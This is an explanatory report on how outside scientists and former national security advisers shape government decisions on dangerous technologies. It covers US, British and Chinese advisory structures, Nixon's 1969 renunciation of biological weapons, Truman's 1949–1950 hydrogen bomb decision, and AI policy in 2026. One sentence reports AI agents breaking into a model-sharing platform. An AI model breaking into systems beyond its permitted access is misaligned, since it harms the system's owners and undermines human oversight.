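# How outside experts and former national security advisers shape state decisions on dangerous new technologies

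## Who advises on national security and where outside experts come in

Small groups of ministers, generals and staff decide what governments do about nuclear weapons, dangerous pathogens and artificial intelligence. Most of the people who understand those technologies work elsewhere, in universities, laboratories, think tanks and companies. Some of them advise governments, either by appointment or on their own initiative, and so do former officials who once belonged to these groups. It is hard to tell whether their advice changes what states do. Any answer has to begin with how these groups work, since outsiders usually need a member to present their arguments.

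Heads of government often have a national security adviser, who runs the process that brings them options on foreign and defence policy. In the United States this is a White House post that needs no Senate confirmation. The adviser commands no troops and runs no embassies. The job's power comes from deciding what senior officials discuss, who attends their meetings and which papers they read beforehand.

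### From an issue to a decision

The American process takes place within the National Security Council (NSC). The name refers to both the president's meeting with senior cabinet members and the committees and staff who prepare it. The current rules come from the White House's *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025), a memorandum that Donald Trump signed on the day he returned to office.

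An issue normally starts in a policy coordination committee, chaired by a member of the NSC staff. Officials of assistant-secretary rank, a few levels below the cabinet, meet there to analyze the issue and develop a first set of options. The Deputies Committee, made up of the departments' second-ranking officials, then checks that the issue is ready for decision. The next level up is the Principals Committee, where cabinet members meet without the president and the national security adviser chairs.

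The principals vote, and they can settle many matters themselves if they reach consensus, which means that every voting member present backs the same option or formally abstains. They vote separately on whether the president needs to see the issue, and a single cabinet secretary can send it to the full NSC, where the president presides, even when everyone agrees on the substance. A formal objection on the substance also sends the issue to the full NSC. After a decision, the staff record it and pass it to the departments, the coordination committees monitor what the departments do about it, and the deputies hold periodic reviews. A principal who thinks the record misstates a decision has three business days to object in writing, and the White House chief of staff makes the final ruling.

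Any voting member may propose an agenda item, but the national security adviser decides whether to include it. For domestic threats, the NSC meets as the Homeland Security Council, and a separate homeland security adviser has the same power. *President Trump Changes National Security Council to Align with New Priorities* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Akin Gump, identifies this partial merger of the two councils as a change from Joe Biden's rules. An outsider with a warning may therefore first have to work out which adviser controls the relevant agenda.

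The staff must "consider a full range of views and options", report disagreements among the principals accurately, and add options of their own when the departments have offered too few. But nobody from outside government has a seat on the council. The president's science adviser is not among its members or regular attendees either, though the energy secretary and the head of the pandemic preparedness office are. The national security adviser can probably invite an outside physicist or virologist to a meeting, but such experts have no right to attend.

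### Britain and China

Britain adopted the American names in 2010, when David Cameron's government set up a National Security Council and appointed a national security adviser. Unlike its American counterpart, the British council is a cabinet committee in which ministers decide collectively under the prime minister. The adviser, usually a career diplomat or civil servant, serves them from the Cabinet Office. Outside scientists have an established route into crisis decisions through the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, which brings in academics and reports to the ministers handling the crisis. The government's chief scientific adviser, often recruited from a university, can convene the group. This route works best once an emergency has begun, which is late for a new kind of danger.

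In China the Communist Party stands above the state and sets security policy. Xi Jinping chairs the party's Central National Security Commission, which was announced in 2013 and whose proceedings are almost entirely secret. No Chinese official has quite the same role as the American national security adviser. The adviser's usual counterpart in talks has been the head of the office that serves the party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission, a post Wang Yi took over in 2023. Many of the experts Chinese leaders consult work at party or state institutes, so even those outside the chain of command are seldom independent of the party-state. The Politburo, the party's top leadership, also invites scholars to lecture at its study sessions. In April 2025 the computer scientist Zheng Nanning spoke to it about AI.

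### Four points of entry

Outside experts can contribute at four stages: getting a danger noticed, framing the options, making the choice, and carrying it out. Access at one stage does not bring access to the next, so a scientist who alerts a president to a danger may have no part in writing the options.

To get a danger noticed, an outside expert has to get it onto an agenda that somebody else controls. Under the American rules, a worried scientist needs a cabinet department or an NSC staff member to raise it, or else has to go around them through Congress or the newspapers. Timing also matters a great deal. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon described problems, proposals and politics as three streams that run mostly independently of one another. He called the short periods when a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide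 "policy windows". People can get a proposal through during a window if they have already prepared it, but they tend to be late if they start drafting only when the window opens.

Washington in 2026 fits the idea of a policy window fairly well. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and more incidents followed. According to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), an AFP report, lawmakers were by then under growing pressure from voters to slow the technology down. At the end of September, AI companies signed a voluntary accord to police themselves, and on October 4 Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Binding federal rules were also proposed, but the proposal that passed was one that a president hostile to regulation could accept. Policy windows are much easier to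 spot afterwards than in advance, so the idea is of limited use to anyone planning a campaign.

Experts may have more influence over how the options are framed, which is less visible work. The standard account in political science is Peter Haas's 1992 idea of an epistemic community, a network of experts who share beliefs about causes and remedies and whom governments consult under uncertainty. Haas argues that ministers who do not understand a problem do not know where their country's interest lies, so whoever explains the problem to them also shapes what will count as a solution.

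One of Haas's cases was the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Atmospheric scientists pressed for controls, together with officials in Washington and at the United Nations who shared their view, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol to limit the gases. But DuPont, the largest producer, had dropped its opposition to international limits the year before. This makes it hard to tell whether the scientists persuaded the governments or the governments acted because limits had become easier to accept. Haas would answer that the scientists helped to change DuPont's position too. Almost every claim that experts changed a security decision raises the same problem.

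In a more recent case, a think tank's proposal reached the head of the new task force through a letter from two senators, though so far it is only an option. In the letter, dated November 17, 2026, and posted on the website of the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), Democrat Maria Cantwell and Republican Michael Rounds urged the task force to launch a national contest to find and repair weaknesses in widely used software with AI. They asked it to build on "Operation Patchlight", a proposal from the Institute for Progress.

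The president or prime minister makes the final decision, and no rule governs whom they consult beforehand. Influence depends on personal access, which need not follow job titles. In December 2026, *Rubio se îndreaptă spre NATO*, a report on the Moldovan news site Deschide.md, described how the envoy Steve Witkoff and Trump's son-in-law Jared Kushner had eclipsed Marco Rubio on Ukraine, although Rubio was both secretary of state and national security adviser. One NATO diplomat complained that nobody knew whether Kushner spoke for Trump. An expert who had spent the year briefing the NSC staff on Ukraine might not have reached the people with the most influence.

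Departments often lack the skills to carry out what the president has ordered, so they turn back to technical experts. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), a memorandum Trump issued on June 5, gave the government's personnel office 120 days to start building a reserve of outside AI experts whom agencies could call on as needed. The companies that signed the September accord agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and how strictly those auditors define a safe model could matter more than its wording.

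### Why advice on these dangers is hard

An emerging technology is one whose capabilities and military or criminal uses are changing faster than the rules for it. Some of these technologies carry a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of harm on the scale of millions of deaths or the breakdown of states. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. A war that killed fifty million people would be a catastrophe, but the survivors could rebuild and learn from it. Governments usually improve their policies by making mistakes and fixing them, which would be impossible after an extinction.

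Advisers on such risks have few or no past cases to go on. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. As a crude model, suppose that the chance of nuclear use is the same every year, *p*, and that the years are independent. The probability of 81 years without an attack is then (1 − *p*)^81, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3.6 per cent. By the usual statistical standard, the record therefore cannot rule out a risk as high as 3.6 per cent a year, which would make a nuclear attack within the next twenty years slightly more likely than not. The record is also compatible with a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, or about 2 per cent over the same twenty years. These two levels of risk would justify very different policies. Human extinction can have no past cases, because nobody would survive to record it. Experts therefore rely on models, analogies and judgement, and officials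 have little evidence for judging whether a confident forecaster is also a good one.

Secrecy limits both outside experts and the officials they advise. The experts don't know what the intelligence agencies know, and an official can always dismiss their advice by hinting that classified information supports a different conclusion. Officials, in turn, hear from fewer people who might correct them. Under White House rules, the need for secrecy is one reason the national security adviser may keep a meeting small, and the June memorandum on AI provided for a classified annex. Secrecy also makes it harder to find out whether advice mattered, because the papers that would show it may stay closed for decades.

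Much of the crucial knowledge about AI has always been outside government. In a January 2025 interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, three days before he left office as Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan argued that AI, unlike atomic weapons, space and the internet in their development, sits outside government and its security clearances, in the hands of private companies. The physicists of the 1940s worked on the bomb for the state, but an official who wants to know what the newest AI model can do has to ask the company that built it, or test it with the company's cooperation. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the new task force is to examine whether AI laboratories should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get round their safeguards. This suggests that officials cannot yet count on hearing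 about them.

Sullivan also recalled a conversation with Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist with large stakes in technology companies. Andreessen argued that a national security adviser should worry about the dangers of AI but also want the world's AI applications to run on American systems. Sullivan thought this was a fair point, though Andreessen was also trying to frame the options and had a financial interest in the outcome.

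### Who holds the AI brief in Washington

At the end of 2026, the Super Intelligence Force, a temporary task force that works alongside the NSC committees, leads on AI. "Super intelligence" has been the administration's official term for AI since an executive order of September 29. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the task force. He previously chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission and led the federal prosecutors in Manhattan. Khaleej Times noted that he has no background in the technology industry.

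His three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, who runs research and engineering at the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, the head of the personnel office. According to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing the Wall Street Journal, the members include Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and two outsiders take part: the investor David Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, George W. Bush's national security adviser and later secretary of state. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

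The task force has 120 days to deliver a report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, counts those days from October 15, when the group adopted its charter, rather than from Trump's announcement on October 4. That puts the deadline at February 12, 2027, unless the White House extends it. At that first meeting, the members commissioned a study from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a body of outside experts. The study is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications (those that serve both civilian and harmful ends), and the control of AI models. Sacks takes part in the task force and also co-chairs the council that will write the study. He was Trump's first "AI czar" until he stepped down earlier in 2026, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence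 chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, an NPR report.

The study may have limited influence. Officials told the Wall Street Journal at the outset that the task force would leave industry with the main role in managing risks, and Clayton said that "the risk of not being first is high". Both statements narrow the options before the experts have reported. Democrats in Congress had a different complaint. Representative Lori Trahan objected that the initiative lacked a durable strategy backed by congressional authority.

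The task force has nonetheless begun to act. It has told AI laboratories to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). CNA reported that its members met on December 3 with the accord's signatories, who promised to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027. The Justice Department has set up its own task force, which a note by the law firm Bracewell, *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), describes as the department's main point of contact with Clayton's task force.

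Secretary of State Marco Rubio is also the national security adviser. He had held the post in an acting capacity since May 2025, and Trump made it formal in September 2026, as Curtis (2026) reported in *Sec. of State Marco Rubio Is Officially Trump's National Security Advisor*. Only Henry Kissinger had held both posts at once before him, from 1973 to 1975. Under the June memorandum, agencies must notify Rubio and the president's science adviser when they keep a supplier whose conduct has repeatedly clashed with the administration's AI policy, and both men review the government's joint strategy for AI risk before publication.

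More than 100 NSC officials went on administrative leave in a reorganisation that Rubio led, according to CiberCuba's *Asistente de Marco Rubio es ascendido a cargo principal de seguridad nacional* (2026), and his longtime aide Mike Needham became deputy adviser in May 2026. NSC staff must gather a full range of views and write the options that the departments have left out, and the reorganisation leaves outside experts with fewer of them to call. Rubio now also runs one of the departments whose disagreements he must, as adviser, present fairly to the president.

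## Two cases of scientific advice: biological weapons in 1969 and the hydrogen bomb in 1949

In 1969 one official on the National Security Council staff, Michael Guhin, handled chemical and biological weapons, and a group of outside scientists knew how to reach him and his boss. That November Richard Nixon gave up the American biological weapons programme, much as they had urged. The government's senior atomic advisers had a stronger formal position in October 1949, when they recommended against building the hydrogen bomb, but Harry Truman went ahead with it three months later. Most of the papers on both decisions are now open, so historians can trace how the advice passed between officials.

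### The review of 1969

The first push for a review came from inside the government. On April 30, 1969, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that he was increasingly worried about the chemical and biological programmes, the policy behind them and how they looked to the public. Laird asked for an immediate review, and Kissinger recommended one to Nixon, according to the State Department's index of the declassified papers, *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*.

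Kissinger ordered the study on May 28 in *National Security Study Memorandum 59* (NSSM 59). He assigned it to an interagency committee, the Political-Military Group, and asked for a report by September 5. The National Security Council memorandum went to the secretaries of state and defense, the director of central intelligence, the head of the arms control agency and the president's science adviser. It called for an analysis of the threat, the main issues and the range of alternatives.

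Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, was a physicist who had signed the 1949 advice against the hydrogen bomb. He could draw on the President's Science Advisory Committee, a body of outside scientists that Nixon abolished a few years later. One of its panels studied the question during the summer and favoured giving up offensive biological weapons.

The interagency study ran late. Kissinger took it up on October 30 in the Review Group, a committee of senior officials who checked papers before the National Security Council saw them. According to the council's minutes, *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), the group sent the study back to have its 11 issues regrouped into three. A summary by the council's staff lists them as biological warfare, chemical warfare, and the use of tear gas and herbicides together with the Geneva Protocol. The Protocol is a 1925 treaty against using gas or germs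 in war, which the United States had signed but not ratified.

This editorial change, which separated biological from chemical weapons, may have mattered as much as any argument. While "chemical and biological warfare" was a single subject, a general could defend biological weapons by pointing to the need for nerve gas, or to the tear gas that American troops were using in Vietnam. Once the questions were separate, a president could give up biological weapons and keep the chemical ones. The staff summary also noted that the United States had no coherent national policy on these weapons, so the programme's defenders had little existing policy to defend.

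The revised study, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), is dated November 10, and the NSC discussed it on November 18. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted to keep a biological programme, but Laird did not back them.

Nixon announced on November 25 that the United States would give up all biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its biological research to defence. It would keep chemical weapons but never use lethal or incapacitating ones first. Nixon had also decided to send the Geneva Protocol to the Senate and to support a British draft treaty banning biological weapons. The formal order of the same day, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) (NSDM 35), begins by abolishing the term "Chemical and Biological Warfare". Kissinger also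 used the order to tell a committee of under secretaries to review the remaining biological research every year.

### Meselson's route to Kissinger

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist best known for an experiment on how DNA copies itself, is the outsider who usually gets the credit. The Future of Life Institute's *From DNA to Banning Biological Weapons With Matthew Meselson and Max Tegmark* (2019) introduces him as a key force behind both the American ratification of the Geneva Protocol and the treaty that later banned biological weapons.

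Meselson came to the subject in the summer of 1963, when the new arms control agency hired six academics to look for ideas. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at 94, he recalled visiting Fort Detrick, the army's biological laboratory in Maryland. A colonel showed him a building with false windows and told him that the army made anthrax spores there because they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought this was the wrong reason to make them, because the United States could afford nuclear weapons and most countries could not. A cheap way of killing whole populations would therefore help almost every country except the United States.

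Meselson knew Kissinger from Harvard. The Meselson Archive's *1969*, a list of Meselson's letters, shows that he declined a post in the new administration in January 1969. By his own account, he then ran into Kissinger on a ramp at Boston airport, where Kissinger asked him what to do about "your thing" and Meselson promised to write him some papers.

In September 1969, Meselson (1969), in *The United States and the Geneva Protocol of 1925*, divided biological and chemical weapons each into lethal and incapacitating types, and asked of each type whether the United States would ever want to use it first. A light aircraft could carry enough lethal germs to kill people across several thousand square miles. But American nuclear forces could already destroy populations, so the country would lose nothing by promising not to use germs, and its main interest was in keeping other countries from acquiring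 them.

He conceded that incapacitating germs might have one military use. If unprotected enemy troops had trapped a large American force, an outbreak of disease behind their lines might slow them down long enough for a rescue. But such a weapon might kill a great many people or disable too few to matter. All this supported joining the Protocol, which forbids using the weapons but lets states develop and stockpile them, though Nixon went much further.

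On July 25, Meselson and the biochemist Paul Doty chaired a conference of 29 people in Massachusetts, among them James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA. Joseph Slater, the president of the Salk Institute, reported the group's conclusions in a letter to Kissinger (Slater 1969). The group thought that a limited stock of chemical weapons in Europe might be reasonable while the Soviet Union had them, but that biological weapons added nothing to the nuclear deterrent. James Russell Wiggins, a former ambassador to the United Nations, proposed that the United States ban its own biological weapons without waiting for other countries. Of the proposals made, his was the closest to Nixon's eventual decision.

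Slater also offered Kissinger a commission of outside experts, but it was never formed. Kissinger replied that the review would consider Slater's suggestions, and the following January he was still apologising for not having met the group. The scientists did get a hearing from Guhin, who prepared Kissinger's papers. Guhin was on the list of participants in July, attended the Review Group in October, and wrote the briefing for a later meeting between Kissinger and Meselson.

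### The extension to toxins

The November announcement left unclear whether toxins counted as biological weapons. Toxins are poisons that living things produce, such as ricin from castor beans or botulinum toxin from a bacterium. Like chemical weapons, they cannot multiply or spread from person to person. But in 1970, making them in quantity required growing plants, animals or bacteria, so their production resembled that of biological weapons.

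A second review, NSSM 85, considered whether to keep toxins. Meselson told Statecraft that the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep them however they were made, Laird wanted to keep only those that chemists could synthesise, and the State Department wanted to keep none. The paper for Nixon had a box to tick for each option.

In *What Policy for Toxins?*, Meselson (1970) argued for giving up all toxin weapons. He reasoned that nerve gas kills few soldiers in a prepared army and mainly slows them down by forcing them into heavy suits. Toxins do not pass through the skin, so troops would need only gas masks, and an attack would kill civilians downwind while hardly hindering the troops. Toxins would be lighter to transport than nerve agents, but this mattered little because a major chemical campaign in Europe would need only some tens of tons of nerve-agent munitions a day, while American forces in Vietnam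 were already using thousands of tons of ordinary munitions a day.

A toxin programme would also keep secret work going at Fort Detrick and at the production plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, which would give foreign governments reason to doubt that the United States had given up germ weapons. In the last part of the paper, on politics, Meselson quoted a Washington Post editorial saying that the president could hardly have renounced typhoid only to embrace botulism.

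Kissinger passed the paper to his staff on January 27. On February 9 Guhin summarised it for him in eight points, including the line about typhoid. Within days Nixon, then at Key Biscayne in Florida, decided to renounce all toxins.

Meselson said that Kissinger telephoned Doty that night to look for a copy of the paper, and later told Meselson that only the passage on the president's credibility had mattered to Nixon. Statecraft's introduction attributes the decision to "one man". That claim has some support, since the paper was in the right office at the right moment and Nixon chose the option it recommended. But the State Department had recommended the same option, and the sentence that supposedly persuaded Nixon had already appeared in one of Washington's main newspapers. The account of what persuaded Nixon also depends on Meselson's memory, half a century later, of something Kissinger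 had told him. In the same interview Meselson misquoted the editorial, replacing typhoid with nerve gas, which is a small mistake but a reason for some caution about the rest of what he recalled.

### How much Meselson mattered

The records from 1969 suggest that Meselson's paper played a more modest role in the main decision. Meselson telephoned Kissinger on the evening of the announcement and asked whether the paper had been useful. According to the White House's record of the call, Kissinger said that it had, because it showed "the outside and inside communities working together". He added that doing the work quietly had made it hard to mobilise opposition. Some of this was surely politeness. Taken at face value, Kissinger's remarks indicate that the paper helped him with the politics of the decision, but they don't show that it changed his mind.

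Even the friendship looks weaker in the documents. The New York Times called Meselson and Kissinger close friends and neighbours. In a letter to Kissinger the same day, Meselson (1969) said he would be glad if this were true but did not even know where Kissinger had lived in Cambridge. In old age, however, he remembered shared lunches and evening seminars, and said that they used to sit in Kissinger's office, both going through divorces, and complain about how cold Harvard was. He may have played down the friendship in 1969 to spare Kissinger embarrassment.

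Meselson's most careful account is probably an email to Kissinger's biographer Niall Ferguson (Meselson 2010). In it, he described himself as a friend and informal consultant "on the periphery" and gave Kissinger a good part of the credit. Kissinger had made every department argue both for and against each option, including options it disliked, so all of them reached Nixon.

The decision also had other causes, which were present well before the September paper. The military case for germ weapons was poor, as the scientists argued, because nuclear weapons could already do the same job and living organisms are unpredictable. But *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of Ed Regis's history of the programme, points out that the programme had only just reached fruition after 25 years, so the weapons had not simply failed. Commanders lacked a situation in which they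 would want to use them.

The Vietnam War made chemical and biological weapons an embarrassing subject for the United States. A chronology by CBW Events quotes a New York Times editorial of April 7, 1969, which argued that defoliating jungle and using gas against Communist troops violated at least the spirit of the Geneva Protocol, and called on Nixon to explain his policy. Three weeks later, Laird wrote to Kissinger about the programmes' public image. In December, the UN General Assembly voted 80 to 3 to interpret the Protocol as covering tear gas. Only the United States, Australia and Portugal voted against.

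The wish for a treaty was another reason to give up the weapons. Britain had submitted a draft ban on biological weapons to the disarmament conference in Geneva that summer, so the United States needed a position on it. Giving up the weapons first turned an awkward question into a diplomatic success. Kissinger sent Nixon a list of people who had praised the decision, including several prominent scientists and two well-known Democrats, Averell Harriman and Cyrus Vance.

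The review would therefore have happened without Meselson, and much of the programme would probably have ended anyway because Laird was unwilling to defend it. Meselson may have affected how complete the renunciation was, more plausibly for toxins than for germs.

Meselson and others also wanted Nixon to give up tear gas and herbicides in war, but they lost, despite having the same access and some of the same arguments. Kissinger told Meselson on November 25 that no major decision was likely until the war was over. Guhin's briefing in February put the use of CS, the main tear gas, at about 100 tons a month in Vietnam, whereas nobody was using germ weapons, so giving them up disrupted no operation. Gerald Ford renounced most first use of tear gas and herbicides in war in 1975, two years after the last American combat troops had left Vietnam.

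### The Soviet programme

Critics of the 1969 decision argue that American scientists persuaded their own government to disarm alone. They note that the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans the weapons but has no inspections, and then expanded its secret programme under the cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

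American officials knew little about the Soviet biological weapons effort when they made their decision in 1969. When Meselson asked the CIA in 1963 what other countries were doing, he found that it had suspicions but very little hard knowledge. Intelligence agencies did prepare an estimate of Soviet chemical and biological capabilities during Nixon's presidency, and Air University includes it in its collection of declassified papers.

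The usual reply is that the decision never depended on Soviet restraint. Meselson argued in 1969 that the United States would lose nothing by giving up biological weapons, because it could answer any attack with nuclear weapons. That was true whether or not the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme. The American programme had existed for a quarter of a century without stopping the Soviet Union from running its own.

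This seems right about American security in a war with the Soviet Union. But the renunciation also had unintended consequences, which Tucker's *Farewell to Germs* examines alongside the decision. Ken Alibek, once the deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon and assumed the Americans were just hiding their programme better. So the American example had little effect on the Soviet Union, the country that mattered most. Its effect on poorer countries, Meselson's main concern, is harder to judge. Few states are known to have built biological weapons since, but Iraq did in the 1980s.

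### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–1950

The scientists of 1949 could not use the argument that nuclear weapons made biological weapons unnecessary, because they were debating nuclear weapons themselves. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29 of that year, sooner than most American officials had expected. Edward Teller and some other physicists wanted to respond with a crash programme for the "super", a bomb that would get most of its energy from fusing hydrogen.

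In 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that made American nuclear weapons, asked its General Advisory Committee whether the country should start a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Congress had created the committee in 1946, and the president appointed its nine members. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory, chaired it. The eight members who met on October 29 and 30 all opposed a crash programme. The ninth, Glenn Seaborg, was abroad, but he had written beforehand that, much as he disliked the prospect, he could not conclude that the country should hold back.

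In its report, the committee gave a determined effort a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years, but it saw serious drawbacks. The design of the day needed tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen, which reactors make with neutrons that could otherwise produce plutonium for ordinary atomic bombs. One neutron yields either a tritium atom, with a mass of 3, or a plutonium atom, with a mass of 239, so making a gram of tritium means giving up about 80 grams of plutonium.

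The members agreed that the United States should not build the weapon, but disagreed about whether to attach conditions. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, DuBridge and the Harvard president James Conant, said in a majority annex that "a super bomb should never be produced". They feared it would become a weapon of genocide and hoped American restraint would set an example. They argued that America's large stock of atomic bombs would be an adequate reply if the Soviet Union built and used a super bomb.

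In making that last claim, the majority was relying heavily on bombs that the United States had yet to build, though the same report did urge the country to build more. The area a blast destroys grows with roughly the two-thirds power of its yield, so a bomb 500 times as powerful as an ordinary one would destroy about 63 times the area (500^(2/3)). The United States had fewer than 200 atomic bombs at the end of 1949, which by this rough calculation could destroy about as much area as three supers.

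Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi signed a minority annex that called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light". Their language was stronger than the majority's, but their proposal was more conditional. They wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in pledging not to develop the bomb. They thought the pledge could work even without inspectors, because nobody could perfect the bomb without a test and other countries could probably detect one. If the Soviet Union refused or cheated, the United States could reconsider.

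Oppenheimer's committee had no counterpart to Kissinger, because the post of national security adviser did not exist in its modern sense before 1953. Its report went to the commission, whose five members were divided. Truman then turned to a special committee made up of Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal. Only Lilienthal sympathised with the scientists. The Joint Chiefs argued that the country could not accept a Soviet hydrogen bomb without having its own. Acheson reportedly wondered how anyone could persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm by example.

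Truman met the three men on January 31, 1950. According to Gordon Arneson, Acheson's aide on atomic matters, the meeting took seven minutes. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, heard that they could, and decided to go ahead. Nobody had offered Moscow the pledge that Fermi and Rabi had proposed. The United States tested its first full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union dropped a comparable bomb in November 1955.

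Historians still disagree about whether the scientists were right. The physicist Herbert York, who had run one of the American weapons laboratories, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could safely have waited. He thought that even if the Soviet Union had built a hydrogen bomb first, the American lead in atomic bombs would have protected the United States while it caught up. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a weakness, and would have pressed on either way. Soviet work on the hydrogen bomb had begun before Truman decided. Sakharov's view counts against the majority's hope of leading by example, but not against York's argument, because York did not assume that the Soviet Union would hold back.

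### What the comparison supports

| | Biological weapons, 1969 | Hydrogen bomb, 1949–1950 |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for the advice | The White House asked the departments and the science adviser; Kissinger also welcomed Meselson's papers | The Atomic Energy Commission asked its official advisory committee |
| Access to the decision-maker | Through Kissinger and his staff | Through a divided commission, then a committee of three with one ally on it |
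| Whether the military objected | The Joint Chiefs did, but the defense secretary did not back them | The Joint Chiefs and the defense secretary both wanted the bomb |
| What the rival was thought to be doing | Running a biological programme, on thin evidence | Able to build a hydrogen bomb, weeks after its first atomic test |
| Cost of following the advice | Small, since nuclear weapons served the same purpose | Possibly the loss of nuclear superiority |

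These two cases are enough to disprove some general rules about scientific advice. Agreement among eminent scientists does not guarantee influence, since all eight committee members present in 1949 gave the same basic advice and did not prevail. The Joint Chiefs do not have a veto either, since Nixon renounced biological weapons over their objections. The cases also count against the idea that official status matters most. Oppenheimer's committee was established by law and had a formal mandate for its inquiry, while Meselson was a professor with some papers and a useful contact.

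These two cases cannot show which of the differences in the table decided the outcome. Access, military opinion, fear of the rival and cost all favoured the scientists more in 1969 than in 1949, and any of these, or some other difference, could have been decisive. The cases are also a poor guide to how often scientific advice succeeds, because both are famous, partly for ending so differently, and nobody has counted the memoranda that national security advisers acknowledged but did not act on.

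Nixon's split decision in 1969 is better evidence, because the president, the adviser and the outside scientists stayed the same. He accepted advice to give up biological weapons, which nobody was using, and rejected advice to give up tear gas, which his army was using every day. The most likely explanation is that giving up tear gas meant a greater military loss, although military resistance rises with the size of the loss and is hard to separate from it. The size of the loss may also explain why Soviet capabilities persuaded Truman to pursue the hydrogen bomb but did not persuade Nixon to keep biological weapons. Officials in 1969 assumed that the Soviet Union could make biological weapons too, but by then the United States had the hydrogen bomb and had less to lose by giving up biological weapons.

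## What former national security advisers do after leaving office

In 1969 Kissinger was national security adviser and the official Meselson had to reach. He left government in January 1977 and spent the rest of his life, almost 47 years, trying to influence other officials. Only about thirty people have been national security adviser, but several have published detailed proposals on nuclear weapons or AI.

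### What they keep and what they lose

Former advisers know how governments, including foreign ones, reach decisions, so they can recognize diplomatic obstacles that an AI researcher might miss. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, recalls that China took more than a year to agree to one sentence about keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. Chinese officials distrust American proposals to reduce risk, and agreeing also meant breaking with Russia, which had opposed similar wording elsewhere.

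Former advisers also know what impresses people in their old job. In a 2025 interview on the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution* ("Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China"), Sullivan said that watching demonstrations of AI models had affected him more than reading descriptions of them. He doubted that demonstrations would move Congress, which he thinks acts on complex subjects only after real harm. He advised AI safety researchers to describe in concrete detail the disasters they fear, along with plans for dealing with them.

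Journalists also listen to former advisers. At 99, Kissinger told a forum at Washington National Cathedral that AI was the new frontier of arms control, and that without limits "it is simply a mad race for some catastrophe". The newspaper columnist David Ignatius devoted a column, *Why Artificial Intelligence is Now a Primary Concern for Henry Kissinger*, to the remark, giving it more attention than most computer scientists could have got for the same warning.

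Former national security advisers lose current intelligence, staff and authority. Sullivan's staff sent him regular memos about the Chinese company DeepSeek for more than a year before its model surprised the world in early 2025, he said in PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China* (2026). At Harvard, he asked his research assistants for in-depth articles on AI's real risks and opportunities, but he said on the podcast that there weren't many. Trump withdrew Sullivan's security clearance in March 2025. This loss probably matters more for AI than it did for nuclear weapons. An adviser who left office in 1966 still understood missiles fairly well in 1969, but three-year-old knowledge of AI models is nearly useless, so a scientist who works on them every day has an advantage over a former adviser.

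Personal contacts do not guarantee that a former adviser will persuade the government. Brent Scowcroft had been national security adviser to President George W. Bush's father, and Bush's own national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, had once worked for Scowcroft. In August 2002 Scowcroft published an article in the Wall Street Journal against invading Iraq. The United States invaded seven months later.

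### Publishing, testifying, teaching and organising

Like Scowcroft, former advisers usually write an article for a national newspaper or for Foreign Affairs, the journal of the Council on Foreign Relations. Books take longer and carry a legal risk, because officials check former colleagues' manuscripts for secrets. In 2020 the Justice Department sued to stop the memoir of John Bolton, Trump's third national security adviser. The judge refused to block publication, mainly because copies had already gone out.

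Congressional committees invite former advisers to testify, as the Senate Armed Services Committee did with H. R. McMaster in March 2021. Universities also hire them to teach. Sullivan holds a Harvard chair named after Kissinger and teaches a course on geopolitics in the age of AI. Some of his students will presumably join the National Security Council staff.

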